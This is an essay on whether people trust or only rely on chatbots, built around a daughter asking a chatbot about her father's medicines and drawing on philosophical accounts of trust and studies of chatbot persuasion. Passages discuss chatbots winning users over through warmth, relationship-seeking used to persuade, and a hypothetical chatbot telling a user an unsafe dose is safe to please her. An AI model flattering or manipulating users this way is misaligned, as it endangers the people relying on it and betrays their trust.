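# Persuasive Chatbots and User Trust: Do People Trust Conversational AI or Only Rely on It?

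## Trust, reliance and the question chatbots raise

A chatbot is a computer program that exchanges messages with people in ordinary language. Many users act on its answers, tell it private things or feel at ease with it, and they often call this trust. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right word. On the most influential accounts, people can trust one another but can only rely on machines, while rival accounts allow that people can trust a machine in the full sense. Psychologists study "trust in AI" with questionnaires and experiments, which do not always measure the kind of trust philosophers are arguing about.

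Current chatbots run on large language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. They then train it to give helpful replies, often using people's ratings of its answers. The model produces each reply piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of the conversation so far. Some chatbots also search the web, but nothing in this process guarantees that a reply is true, and a false reply can have the same fluency and tone as a correct one.

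Chatbots give people more to respond to than earlier tools did. A satellite navigation system does one job, and a search engine returns a list of pages whose publishers the user can look up. A chatbot takes up almost any subject, fits its answer to details the user gave earlier in the conversation, and can add sympathy or encouragement. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) describe a shift from voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri to systems with much more general abilities. They cite evidence that people build relationships with human-like machines similar to those they build with other people, and that human-like behaviour may even make up for low reliability. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on systems such as autopilots and factory controllers, Lee and See (2004) had already noted that people may attribute intentions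 to a machine once it talks. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, expects people to mistake AI systems for friends when they are services.

Suppose a woman looks after her elderly father, who takes several medicines. Every evening she asks a chatbot questions such as whether two tablets can be taken together, what to do about a missed dose, or whether his dizziness is a side effect. The replies are clear and warm, and offer some reassurance that she is caring for him well. For the first few weeks she checks them against the leaflets in the medicine boxes. They agree, so she stops checking. Months later, a pharmacist tells her that one of the answers was wrong.

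### Relying and trusting

She certainly relied on the chatbot. Many philosophers follow Richard Holton's definition of reliance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* quotes. On this definition, to rely on something happening is to make plans that assume it will happen. A person can do this despite having doubts, and can also rely on objects, as anyone who sets an alarm clock does.

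Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further attitude, but they disagree about what that attitude is. The standard example of the difference between reliance and trust comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). The philosopher Immanuel Kant supposedly took his daily walk through Königsberg so punctually that his neighbours relied on him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habit and not on any goodwill towards them. Baier also describes how reliance can outlive trust. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but they count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

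Later philosophers drew a betrayal test from Baier's account. On this test, a person trusted if a breach warrants feeling betrayed, and only relied if it warrants disappointment. Baier's own phrase was "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most of the literature ignores the milder reaction, feeling let down.

For Baier, trust goes beyond mere reliance because the truster relies on the other's goodwill. Other agent-centred accounts, on which only something with a mind or will can be trusted, replace goodwill with commitments or responsiveness. Non-agential accounts do not require a mind. Kant's neighbours are the standard example of reliance without trust, but Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that on non-agential accounts they did trust him if their reliance had become unthinking.

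Trust also involves giving up some control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond a certain threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts them. During the weeks when the daughter checked the leaflets, she had a good chance of catching a mistake before it reached her father. After the evening she put them away, she had almost no chance, so her exposure grew even though the chatbot had not changed.

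Trust is usually a three-place relation, though people often name only the person they trust: A trusts B to do X, or in Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. However kind his intentions, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents trusted him with the child and not with the decor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* mentions Karen Jones's objection that this formula misses "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines.

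The formula is useful for chatbots because they take on so many tasks. The daughter might trust one to explain a leaflet but not to set a dose. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that the question should be "Trust which AI to do what?" rather than "Do people trust AI?" They cite a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half of whom said they were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI, the category that includes chatbots. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about tablets is using generative AI for a healthcare question, so it is hard to know which of the two attitudes they bring to it.

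### What psychologists measure

Psychologists and engineers needed definitions of trust they could use in studies. The most widely used one comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the trusting party. The definition applies whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other.

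Like the philosophers, Mayer and colleagues think trust requires more than predictability. Employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do it again, so they keep bad news to themselves. Mayer and colleagues also limit their definition to cases where the trusting person perceives the other party as acting with volition. Because this limit concerns only perception, a user who believes a chatbot has a will of its own could satisfy it even if the chatbot has none, but a user who thinks of the chatbot as a text generator could not.

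Lee and See, who wrote about automation, do not limit trust in this way. They define it as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. That the daughter trusted the chatbot more or less follows from this definition, since she expected it to help her care for her father and both of them stood to lose if it failed. A philosopher who denies that anyone can trust a machine could accept every finding that uses this definition, but she would say the findings are about confident reliance, not trust.

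The two definitions also differ in that Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues treat it as an intention. *Trust Us*, which tries to reconcile them, proposes that people form the intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive. For example, someone can think highly of a chatbot's medical answers and still refuse to act on one about insulin because the risk seems too high.

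Most psychological research arranges these elements in a chain, which Everett and colleagues describe as follows. A person forms an impression of how trustworthy a system is, called its perceived trustworthiness. This impression leads to trust, an attitude of willingness to rely on the system. Trust may then lead to trusting behaviour, such as following advice or handing over a task. Actual trustworthiness, the qualities that make the system deserve trust, affects this chain only through the person's impression, which forms quickly from few and sometimes irrelevant cues.

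The links between a system's design, people's trust in it and their use of it often fail. Making a system easier to interpret should help people judge it, but the evidence on whether this raises their trust is mixed. Many people also say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. Lee and See note that a control room operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

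Reliance without matching trust is more of a problem for inferring attitudes from behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. Following a chatbot's advice is therefore weak evidence that someone trusts it, and professed distrust is weak evidence that they will ignore it. Many questionnaires also mix items about the system ("Is ChatGPT reliable?") with items about the user's own trust, so a single score combines how reliable people think the system is with how much they trust it.

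### Thinking, feeling, and what people expect

Psychologists also distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of the other party's capacities, from affective trust, which rests on an emotional response to that party. The daughter gained some cognitive trust from weeks of seeing the chatbot's answers match the leaflets, and some affective trust from its warm replies at the end of a long day.

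These two attitudes overlap, and a researcher could not always tell them apart. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately a feeling, though one that reasoning influences, and they hold that feeling sways reasoning more than the reverse. Baier goes further in *Trust*, a later set of lectures. She uses trust as her example of why philosophers should not sort mental states into believing, feeling and willing, since trust, if it is any of these, is all three. She writes that trust has its own "feel", which people notice mostly when it is absent, for instance when they move from a safe neighbourhood to a tense one. If that is right, the warm tone may have changed how the daughter weighed her evidence, and asking her which of the two she went by would not settle the question.

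Performance trust is confidence that a system works well, while moral trust is confidence that it is honest and means well. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire on this distinction. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction, lists the questionnaire's sixteen items in its entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). The performance items include "predictable", "consistent", "skilled" and "competent", and the moral items include "sincere", "candid", "principled" and "has integrity".

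Respondents seem to distinguish the two. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) studied 798 people using four scenarios with robots in different roles. The robot's behaviour changed for better or worse in one of four respects: reliability, capability, ethics or sincerity. The questionnaire detected the change in all four, but the answers fell best into two groups, one for reliability and capability and the other for ethics and sincerity. In *Trust*, a survey of robot experiments, Law and Scheutz (2019) similarly divide the field into performance-based and relation-based trust.

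Robots in scenarios differ from chatbots in daily use. Everett and colleagues report a meta-analysis that covers both. It found that a system's performance predicted trust in every category of AI, but relatively less for social robots and chatbots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. Moral impressions may therefore matter more for chatbots, but the finding does not show that they do. The reviewers also stress that moral trust in this sense describes the person doing the trusting. Someone can judge a chatbot sincere, and score high on the scale, whether or not a chatbot can be sincere.

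Moral trust and performance trust can each have a cognitive or an affective basis. A patient may have solid evidence that a nurse is honest, which gives moral trust a cognitive basis. The daughter may have been readier to believe that the chatbot was accurate because its tone was kind, which would be performance trust with an affective basis. This combination is probably the most worrying in a medical setting, since a kind tone is poor evidence that a chatbot is right about drug interactions.

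### Three separate questions

Arguments about trust in chatbots often go wrong because they treat three questions as one: what attitude users have, whether that attitude counts as trust, and whether it is warranted.

The question of attitude is a psychological question about what users feel and do. Calling the attitude "trust" would prejudge the matter, so this report uses the neutral term "trust-like attitude" for whatever attitude a user has towards a chatbot when she defers to it, confides in it or feels safe with it. The daughter clearly had such an attitude.

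Whether a trust-like attitude counts as trust depends on what trust is, and a survey of users cannot settle that alone. Everett and colleagues add that even if the philosophers are correct that AI cannot take part in a relationship of trust, people may still treat it as though it could. They cite a preprint whose participants thought "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say, but did not think the same about trusting the moon or the number five. This is good evidence about how people talk, but weaker evidence that they mean the same thing as when they say they trust a friend, because, as Viehoff notes, people also speak of trusting Google Maps or a phone's battery. Trusting a battery might sound natural, and trusting the moon odd, simply because the battery has a job to do for its owner and the moon has none.

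Trust can be warranted in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for example because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. Trust can be one without the other, as when a careful person has excellent evidence that a skilled impostor is trustworthy. Manzini and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction and focus on evidence, reasoning that users have nothing else to go on. Lee and See use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and their examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Philosophers also call an attitude fitting when its object has the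 features the attitude presents it as having. If trusting someone involves taking them to have goodwill, then trust in a thing without goodwill is unfitting however well the thing performs.

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. The victim of a confidence trickster trusts him, but that trust is not well-grounded. Some paper-mill operators in Lee and See's review rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, so reliance may have been warranted even though the operators lacked trust. A user might defer to a chatbot on spelling and rightly feel quite safe doing so, while an agent-centred philosopher denies that this is trust.

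The daughter's attitude is clear, but whether it counts as trust depends on which account of trust is correct. The story leaves out facts we would need to judge whether her attitude was warranted. Her weeks of checking gave her evidence about the chatbot, but only on matters the leaflets covered, and a question about how several drugs act together in an old man may be much harder. A single wrong answer doesn't prove that she should never have relied on the chatbot, since pharmacists make mistakes too. It would help to know how often the chatbot errs on questions like hers, and how badly.

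## The argument that users can rely on chatbots but not trust them

Agent-centred accounts support an argument that the daughter never trusted her chatbot. On these accounts, trusting someone means taking them to have something that a program lacks, so she could rely on the program as heavily as she liked without trusting it. Philosophers disagree about what that something is, and Viehoff sorts their answers into four groups: goodwill, responsiveness to the truster, the standing of a responsible person, and a commitment. The disagreement matters because chatbots lack some of these much more clearly than others.

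### What a truster has to think or feel

Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by arguing that trust depends on the other person's goodwill. A customer can rely on a shopkeeper not to sell poisoned food because he wants to make a profit, but she trusts him when she counts on him to care whether his customers are harmed. Baier describes trust as "accepted vulnerability" to ill will that the truster regards as possible but does not expect. She allows that trust can be unconscious, and the person trusted need not know about it.

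In her later lectures, Baier contrasts trustworthiness with "mechanical dependability", using a story by John Updike. A father coaxes his three-year-old son to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool, but fails to catch him. The boy's mother slaps the father. She will attack anyone who endangers her child, as dependably as a mother cat or, Baier adds, a well-programmed robot. Yet the boy grows up trusting his father and distrusting her. Baier does not think he is foolish, because his father was fond of him and had only misjudged the catch. For Baier, trusting someone means giving them some discretion over how to look after one's good, and the benefit of the doubt when the first result is unpleasant.

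In her 1996 article "Trust as an Affective Attitude", Karen Jones kept Baier's idea that trust involves goodwill. Baier had treated trust as a combination of belief, feeling and intention, but Jones made the feeling central. In her account, someone who trusts is optimistic about the other person's goodwill and competence, and expects that person to respond favourably to the thought of being counted on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with a man who lends his neighbour garden tools. He trusts her to return them only if he is optimistic that she will, whether or not he also believes it.

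Optimism of this kind affects how a person interprets evidence. Jones wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another". If the neighbour is late returning the tools, an optimistic lender supposes that she has had a busy week, while a suspicious one supposes that she has no regard for him. Each finds support in the same evidence for the attitude he started with. Trust therefore affects how the truster interprets the other person's actions before he forms any belief about whether she is reliable.

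In *Response to Nancy Daukas*, Jones (2012) gives one reason to think that trust is a feeling. She points out that self-trust, the confidence people have in their own thinking, can conflict with a person's own judgement of how reliable she is, and that it responds to that judgement slowly and imperfectly. Emotions often behave in the same way. A nervous passenger can be certain that flying is safe and still grip the armrest. Jones concedes that Daukas can fairly ask why anyone should suppose that beliefs are shallower or easier to change than feelings. Jones's argument also concerns only self-trust, though it would be surprising if trust in others never lagged behind judgement.

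Critics doubt that optimism is enough for trust. A woman may lend £100 to a relative who never repays his debts and stay hopeful about the loan, even though she stopped trusting him years ago. Philosophers who think trust includes a belief can easily explain why her hope isn't trust, since she doesn't believe he will repay her. Jones needs another way to distinguish trust from hopeful wishing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Onora O'Neill for the objection that trust does not require presuming goodwill in others. A patient, for example, may know that her doctor finds her irritating and still trust him to treat her properly. In 1996 Jones could reply that goodwill includes conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of her later theory, rejects this reply on the grounds that if goodwill covers benevolence, honesty, conscientiousness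 and integrity, the word is a "meaningless catch all" for any positive motive.

Jones's later theory replaces goodwill with responsiveness. B is trustworthy for A in some domain if B is competent there and would treat the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, but not easily. The irritated doctor counts as trustworthy because a conscientious doctor gives weight to his patients' reliance on him whether he likes them or not. Jones thinks people need a separate concept for this because only humans can take into account that someone else's plans depend on them. People can build embankments against a river, and a dog can anticipate what another dog will do, but neither case involves this ability.

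Behaviour alone does not show responsiveness. A man who is afraid of someone keeps careful track of what that person expects of him, but he does so to avoid punishment, and he stops attending to the person's needs once the threat is gone. Self-interest fails in the same way, and Jones illustrates this with a case from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer use army funds for private gain, and Trifonov meets the officer's expectations only because he profits from doing so. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that there was any arrangement.

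Paul Faulkner's account of affective trust is a theory of the same kind. The truster thinks the other person ought to be dependable and expects him to be so for that reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Faulkner also recognises predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will prove dependable. He counts it as a genuine form of trust, though its failure warrants only disappointment. Defenders of trust in chatbots could use this account, since a user can predict that a chatbot will be right. Viehoff, however, classes Faulkner's theory as agent-centred.

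Trust may not require responsiveness at all. Nickel (2012) argues in *Trust and Testimony* that a truster need not believe that her reliance will motivate the other person. Baier's examples suggest the same, because if people often trust others who don't know they are being trusted, they cannot always expect those others to take their reliance into account.

Richard Holton argued in 1994 that trust differs from reliance because the truster takes a "participant stance", which means treating the other as a person responsible for what he does and being ready to feel betrayed by him. Holton did not specify a motive that the trusted person must have. He pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, so trust must involve more than relying on goodwill. Katherine Hawley objected that Holton's own condition is also too weak. Her partner might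 come to rely on her to cook every night and treat her as a responsible person without trusting her to do it. She might not want it to become a matter of trust.

Hawley's alternative, also from 2014, is that one person trusts another to do something when he thinks she is committed to doing it and relies on her to follow through. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch because she misjudges quantities, a coworker who counts on her leftovers is only relying on her. If the two have agreed to eat together and she has told him what she will bring, he can reasonably feel betrayed when she arrives with nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the commitment may be implicit, come with a role, or even be to somebody else. The person's motive doesn't matter, so someone who keeps her word out of vanity is still trustworthy in that respect.

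Even this broad condition has counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted man in the navy whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, so the man trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, which meant trusting them to break a commitment. He felt betrayed when they did their duty.

### From people to chatbots

The argument against trust in chatbots does not depend on choosing among these accounts. It can be set out as follows:

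1. To trust is to rely on someone while taking them to have goodwill, responsiveness, responsibility for their actions or a commitment.
2. A chatbot has none of these.
3. An attitude that ascribes to its object something the object lacks is not trust.

So users rely on chatbots and do not trust them.

Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery, but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She interpreted "having a will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. Her account therefore rules out trust in a chatbot only if the chatbot is mere machinery and not an artificial agent, and anyone who claims this has to argue for it from what chatbots are like.

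Viehoff names Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley, both writing in 2020, among the philosophers who oppose extending the language of trust to things that are not agents. According to Masotti's *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Ryan holds that trust requires the trusted party to have the right kind of affective states. Masotti also discusses Dorsch and Deroy (2024), who require moral reasons instead. On their view, a truster expects the other party to do the right thing for the right reasons, and current AI systems cannot be trustworthy because they cannot act for moral reasons.

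Requiring a feeling is different from requiring moral reasons. A cold but principled pharmacist might have no relevant emotion about her customers and still check their prescriptions because she thinks she owes it to them. She would meet only the second requirement. If an emotion is required, the doctor who dislikes his patient becomes a problem again. Requiring moral reasons avoids that difficulty, but defenders of this version must then show that nothing in a chatbot's working counts as acting for a reason.

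Defenders of non-agential accounts would reject the argument's first premise, since they deny that trust involves taking the other party to have any of the four things. We can suppose for now that it does.

### Whether chatbots lack what trust ascribes

The case against goodwill in chatbots is the strongest. The philosopher Grace Helton makes it in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (2026), an essay about friendship. She holds that two people are friends only if each cares about the other for the other's own sake, and that this caring disposes each to look after the other. She grants that a language model can give care in one sense, because its reassuring words can benefit the person who reads them. But she argues that it cannot care about that person, because it lacks consciousness, passions and a rich sense of what matters.

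Much of Helton's essay is about whether a human can be a friend to a chatbot, which trust does not require. Her claim about the model's side of the relationship does bear on trust. If she is right, the daughter drew real comfort from the replies each evening, but the replies did not come from goodwill.

Helton mostly assumes that current models lack these states. She notes that some theorists ascribe beliefs or intentions to models, but that few seriously propose consciousness or emotion. One reader asked what justified her further assumption that models have no interests of their own, since having a desire that can be satisfied or frustrated might be enough for having an interest. Another reader defended her, arguing that if the functions a model learned in training explain its behaviour, there is no need to posit desires as well. Helton agreed and compared this principle to Morgan's Canon,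 a rule in animal psychology against crediting an animal with a higher mental capacity when a lower one explains what it does.

Helton also compares chatbots with the human visual system, which learns, makes predictions and assigns weights to things one could loosely call values. Nobody thinks the visual system has desires, which is a good reason not to infer desires from learning and prediction alone. It is a weaker reason to deny desires to a system that also converses, makes plans and carries out tasks. Her appeal to simplicity is limited too, because an explanation in terms of mechanism and one in terms of desires can both be correct. A complete account of someone's nerve cells would not show that she has no desires. Helton also holds that desire requires experience and that models have none, which would rule out desires in chatbots. Anyone who doubts either claim can resist her conclusion,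 but they would still need a positive reason to think that a chatbot wishes its users well. Warm sentences are poor evidence of that, because developers trained the system to produce replies people like.

Some philosophers, including Starke and colleagues (2022), defend treating AI systems as intentional, which means explaining and predicting what a system does by ascribing beliefs and aims to it. Viehoff lists their work among accounts of trust in AI. Chess players treat a program as intentional when they say that it wants to protect its queen, and this often works. It may also help support the claim that chatbots are the artificial agents that Jones's account allows for. But something can have beliefs and aims without goodwill. Treating a swindler as intentional would help his victim predict what he will do, even though he has no goodwill toward the victim. Baier's account of trust would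 require the chatbot to aim at the daughter's good, and even if it were useful to ascribe that aim to the chatbot, this would not show that the chatbot had it.

It is harder to deny outright that chatbots are responsive to a person's reliance on them. Masotti compares AI systems to calculators, which do not treat that reliance as a reason for giving one output instead of another. The comparison fits chatbots less well, because a calculator gives the same sum whatever its owner's circumstances, while a chatbot's reply may well change. If the daughter types that her father is about to swallow the tablet and that she has nobody else to ask, the chatbot might add a warning or the number of a poisons helpline.

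Jones's cases of fear and self-interest show that someone can track another person's dependence without treating it as a reason. Training may have favoured cautious replies to worried people because raters approved of them. Testing whether the daughter's dependence itself makes a difference would require cases where the reply likely to win approval differs from the one she depends on the chatbot to give, such as when she badly wants to hear that an unsafe dose is safe. A chatbot that reassured her would resemble Trifonov. One that warned her would pass this behavioural test, but Jones also requires a trustworthy person to give the other's reliance a justifying role in her deliberation, at least when something prompts her to deliberate. Some current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that text could mention the user's dependence, but whether producing it counts as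 deliberating is as contested as other questions about machine minds.

Masotti also addresses theories on which trust requires shared values, arguing that chatbots such as Replika, which is sold as a companion, exist to maximise subscriptions, and that their users don't value this. The argument seems weak. A pharmacy chain also exists to make money, but its pharmacists can still care whether customers get the right tablets. A company's purpose in building a system is some evidence of what the system will do, but it doesn't by itself determine what values, if any, the system has.

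Helton's argument has little force on Hawley's account, because a commitment counts whatever its motive. Suppose the chatbot had written, on the first evening, that it would warn the daughter about any dangerous combination of medicines. A pharmacist who wrote this would be making a commitment, but it is doubtful that the chatbot would be, because a commitment must bind someone who is answerable for breaking it, and the daughter could demand nothing of the program afterwards. Holton's participant stance faces the same difficulty, because taking that stance means treating the other party as answerable. The company that runs the chatbot is answerable and may have made commitments of its own, but trusting the company is different from trusting the chatbot.

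### Trusting something that does not deserve it

Even if chatbots have no goodwill, no responsiveness in Jones's sense, no responsibility and no commitments, users may still trust them. To conclude otherwise, one must also assume that an attitude is not trust if it attributes to its object a quality the object lacks. As stated, that assumption is false. A swindler's victim wrongly believes that he has goodwill, but she still trusts him, and he exploits that trust. Baier lists trusting "the untrustworthy who parade as trustworthy" among the most common diseases of a trust relationship, and she does not treat it as a case where trust is missing.

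The argument conflates having an attitude with that attitude being fitting. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* explains fittingness by comparing trust with fear. Fear presents its object as dangerous, so it is fitting when the object is dangerous. A walker who jumps back from a harmless grass snake is afraid, but her fear is unfitting. Likewise, trust presents its object as trustworthy, so it is fitting when the object is trustworthy.

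Given that distinction, the first two premises support the more modest conclusion that anyone who thinks a chatbot has goodwill, or one of the proposed alternatives to it, is mistaken. Masotti holds a similar position. He defines trust as misplaced if and only if the trusted party is not trustworthy, and he argues that displays of compassion and guilt lead people to trust AI systems that do not deserve it. His worry about misplaced trust in chatbots therefore assumes that people do trust them.

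A defender of the original argument might answer that a swindler is the right kind of thing to trust because he has a will and could have wished his victim well, whereas a chatbot, like a kettle, is not. Viehoff calls things "trust-apt" if assessments of trust correctly apply to them, and on agent-centred accounts a chatbot is not trust-apt. But being wrong about what kind of thing something is does not usually stop a person from having an attitude toward it. A child who is afraid of a monster under the bed is really afraid, although nothing is there. Similarly, if the daughter's chat service had falsely told her that a human pharmacist was typing every reply, she would have believed, felt and done just what she would have with a real pharmacist. Denying that she trusted whoever was answering her would make the presence of trust depend on a fact that had no effect on her mind.

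Some attitudes may depend on facts about their object. Helton considers a user who sincerely wants to look after her chatbot for its own sake, and denies that the user has the disposition that friendship requires. In Helton's view, the chatbot has interests only in the sense that a car has an interest in regular servicing, so it has no "sake" for the user to serve. Helton prefers to define the disposition partly by its object because friendship is valuable as a mutual relationship. Could one define trust in the same way?

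Baier and Hawley both allow that a person can trust someone who knows nothing about it, so a definition of trust that requires mutuality would not fit their accounts. Mutuality matters more to what people call a relationship of trust, in which each party recognises the other's part. If chatbots recognise nothing, the daughter had no such relationship with hers. She may still have trusted it, just as a fan can adore a singer he has no relationship with.

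Viehoff reports that Jonathan Tallant (2019) reaches much the same conclusion, that people can trust things that are not agents only by wrongly attributing an agent's features to them. On this view, a fully informed speaker who said she trusted such a thing would be speaking metaphorically.

The argument can be rescued by basing it on what users attribute to chatbots rather than on what chatbots are like. A user who knows that there is no goodwill, responsiveness, responsibility or commitment behind a chatbot's replies, and therefore attributes none to it, only relies on it. This version is sound if trust requires attributing at least one of these qualities. But it covers only users who actually attribute none of them, and information about how language models work can't show how many such users there are.

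A user who knows that a chatbot has no commitments may still trust it, depending on what trust is. On Hawley's account she can't, because trust includes believing that the chatbot has a commitment, and she is sure that it has none. But on Jones's early account, the optimism involved in trust is a feeling, and if it resembles the nervous passenger's fear, it can persist in a person who would deny every belief that would make sense of it. A user could sincerely say that the chatbot is a text generator and still feel, after a bad day, that it is on her side.

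### Three verdicts on the daughter

An agent-centred philosopher can therefore reach three different verdicts when someone says that she trusts a chatbot. She may have misplaced trust, relying on the chatbot and also holding the further attitude towards it, though it does not merit that attitude. She may merely rely on it, planning on its answers being right without holding the further attitude. Or she may be speaking metaphorically, knowing that "trust" is not literally true, as when a lecturer in Viehoff's example complains that his laptop "loves to crash". Someone who merely relies on a chatbot may well use "trust" in this metaphorical way.

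Most of what the daughter did fits either misplaced trust or mere reliance. She asked the chatbot questions every evening and acted on the answers. Weeks of correct answers are enough to explain why she stopped checking the leaflets, whether or not she was optimistic about the chatbot's goodwill. People stop testing a new thermometer against the old one for the same reason. Even if the chatbot had talked her out of a worry, she might have treated it only as a good source of information.

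If she thought of the chatbot as a quick way to look up what the leaflets contain, and would have switched to another service as soon as a better one appeared, she merely relied on it. If she then told a friend that she trusted it, an agent-centred philosopher would take that as metaphor. But if she thought it would never tell her anything that might hurt her father, because it knew how much she worried about him, she was relying on its goodwill. On Baier's account or Jones's, she did trust it, although her trust was misplaced because the goodwill did not exist.

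She may well have been somewhere between the two. She knew she was writing to a program, but its kind replies still affected her. On Hawley's account, this would be mere reliance unless she also believed the program had a commitment to her. It might count as trust on Jones's early account, depending on how she read the evidence.

The daughter's reaction to a contradiction could show whether she trusted the chatbot or only relied on it. For example, the chatbot might advise her one evening to skip a missed dose after advising her the week before to give it late. If she only relied on it, she should then think a little less of it, as she would of a reference book with two different entries for the same drug. If she assumed that it must have noticed something new about her father and was looking out for him, she would be giving it the benefit of the doubt that people give to someone who means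 well. That assumption would also keep her from noticing that at least one of the two answers might be wrong.

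## Whether being persuaded by a chatbot shows trust in it

If trust is a feeling, as on Jones's early account, people might trust a chatbot that they know to be only a program, but it takes evidence to show that real users do. Experiments on persuasion seem a good place to look, since people often change their minds more readily for someone they like and believe to mean well. They suggest this argument:

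1. Chatbots change what people believe and do.
2. They do so partly by winning an affective commitment, a feeling towards the chatbot, such as warmth or optimism about its intentions, that goes beyond judging it to be accurate.
3. On affective accounts of trust, such as Jones's, that commitment is trust.

So some of the people whom chatbots persuade also trust them.

Chatbots may persuade users partly because users feel affection for them. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities. A relationship-seeking system produces output that encourages users to treat it as a social partner. Gausen says the two often combine, for example when a system uses its rapport with someone to persuade them more effectively. If this is common, chatbots should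 persuade less when they show less warmth, and they should be most persuasive to the users who feel warmest towards them.

### How much chatbots change minds

In the best-known early study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) tested a chatbot called DebunkBot. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed, and the chatbot argued against it. Landes, Francis and Everett report in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) that belief in the theories fell by 20% on average, with no significant further change two months later.

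Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on their own re-analysis of the DebunkBot transcripts, which found that resistance played a central role among the people most invested in a theory. Some participants attributed human failings to the chatbot, such as gullibility. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Their low opinion of the chatbot's character may have kept these people from changing their minds, or they may have insulted it because they had already decided not to. Even if distrust does block persuasion, it does not follow that trust produces it. A customer who thinks a salesman is sensible may still buy from him only because she likes the price.

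*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest test of what makes chatbots persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a language model instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured a model's effect as the difference in average agreement between the two groups afterwards.

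That difference was 11.8 points for the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o released in March 2025, 10.5 for the larger GPT-4.5, 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3 and 8.6 for an older GPT-4o from August 2024. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in how OpenAI trained them after they had learned to predict text. That later training mattered more than size, since the researchers estimated that a model built with ten times the computing power would gain only 1.6 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

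The researchers also tried to make the models more persuasive. In one method, a second model scored at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. Tailoring the conversation to the participant's views or background added only about 0.4 points on average.

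The most useful comparison for the argument from persuasion is between the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues asked the models to use. One was deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judging and exchange personal stories. If rapport were a large part of what makes chatbots persuasive, this strategy should have done well, but it did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The best strategy was to offer facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the simple instruction. However, the model may be bad at deep canvassing, and listening leaves it less time to present evidence. The comparison therefore suggests that rapport is a poor substitute for facts, but it doesn't show whether adding rapport would make facts more persuasive.

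The number of factual claims also helped to explain why some models and methods were more persuasive than others. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models that their developers had already trained for conversation.

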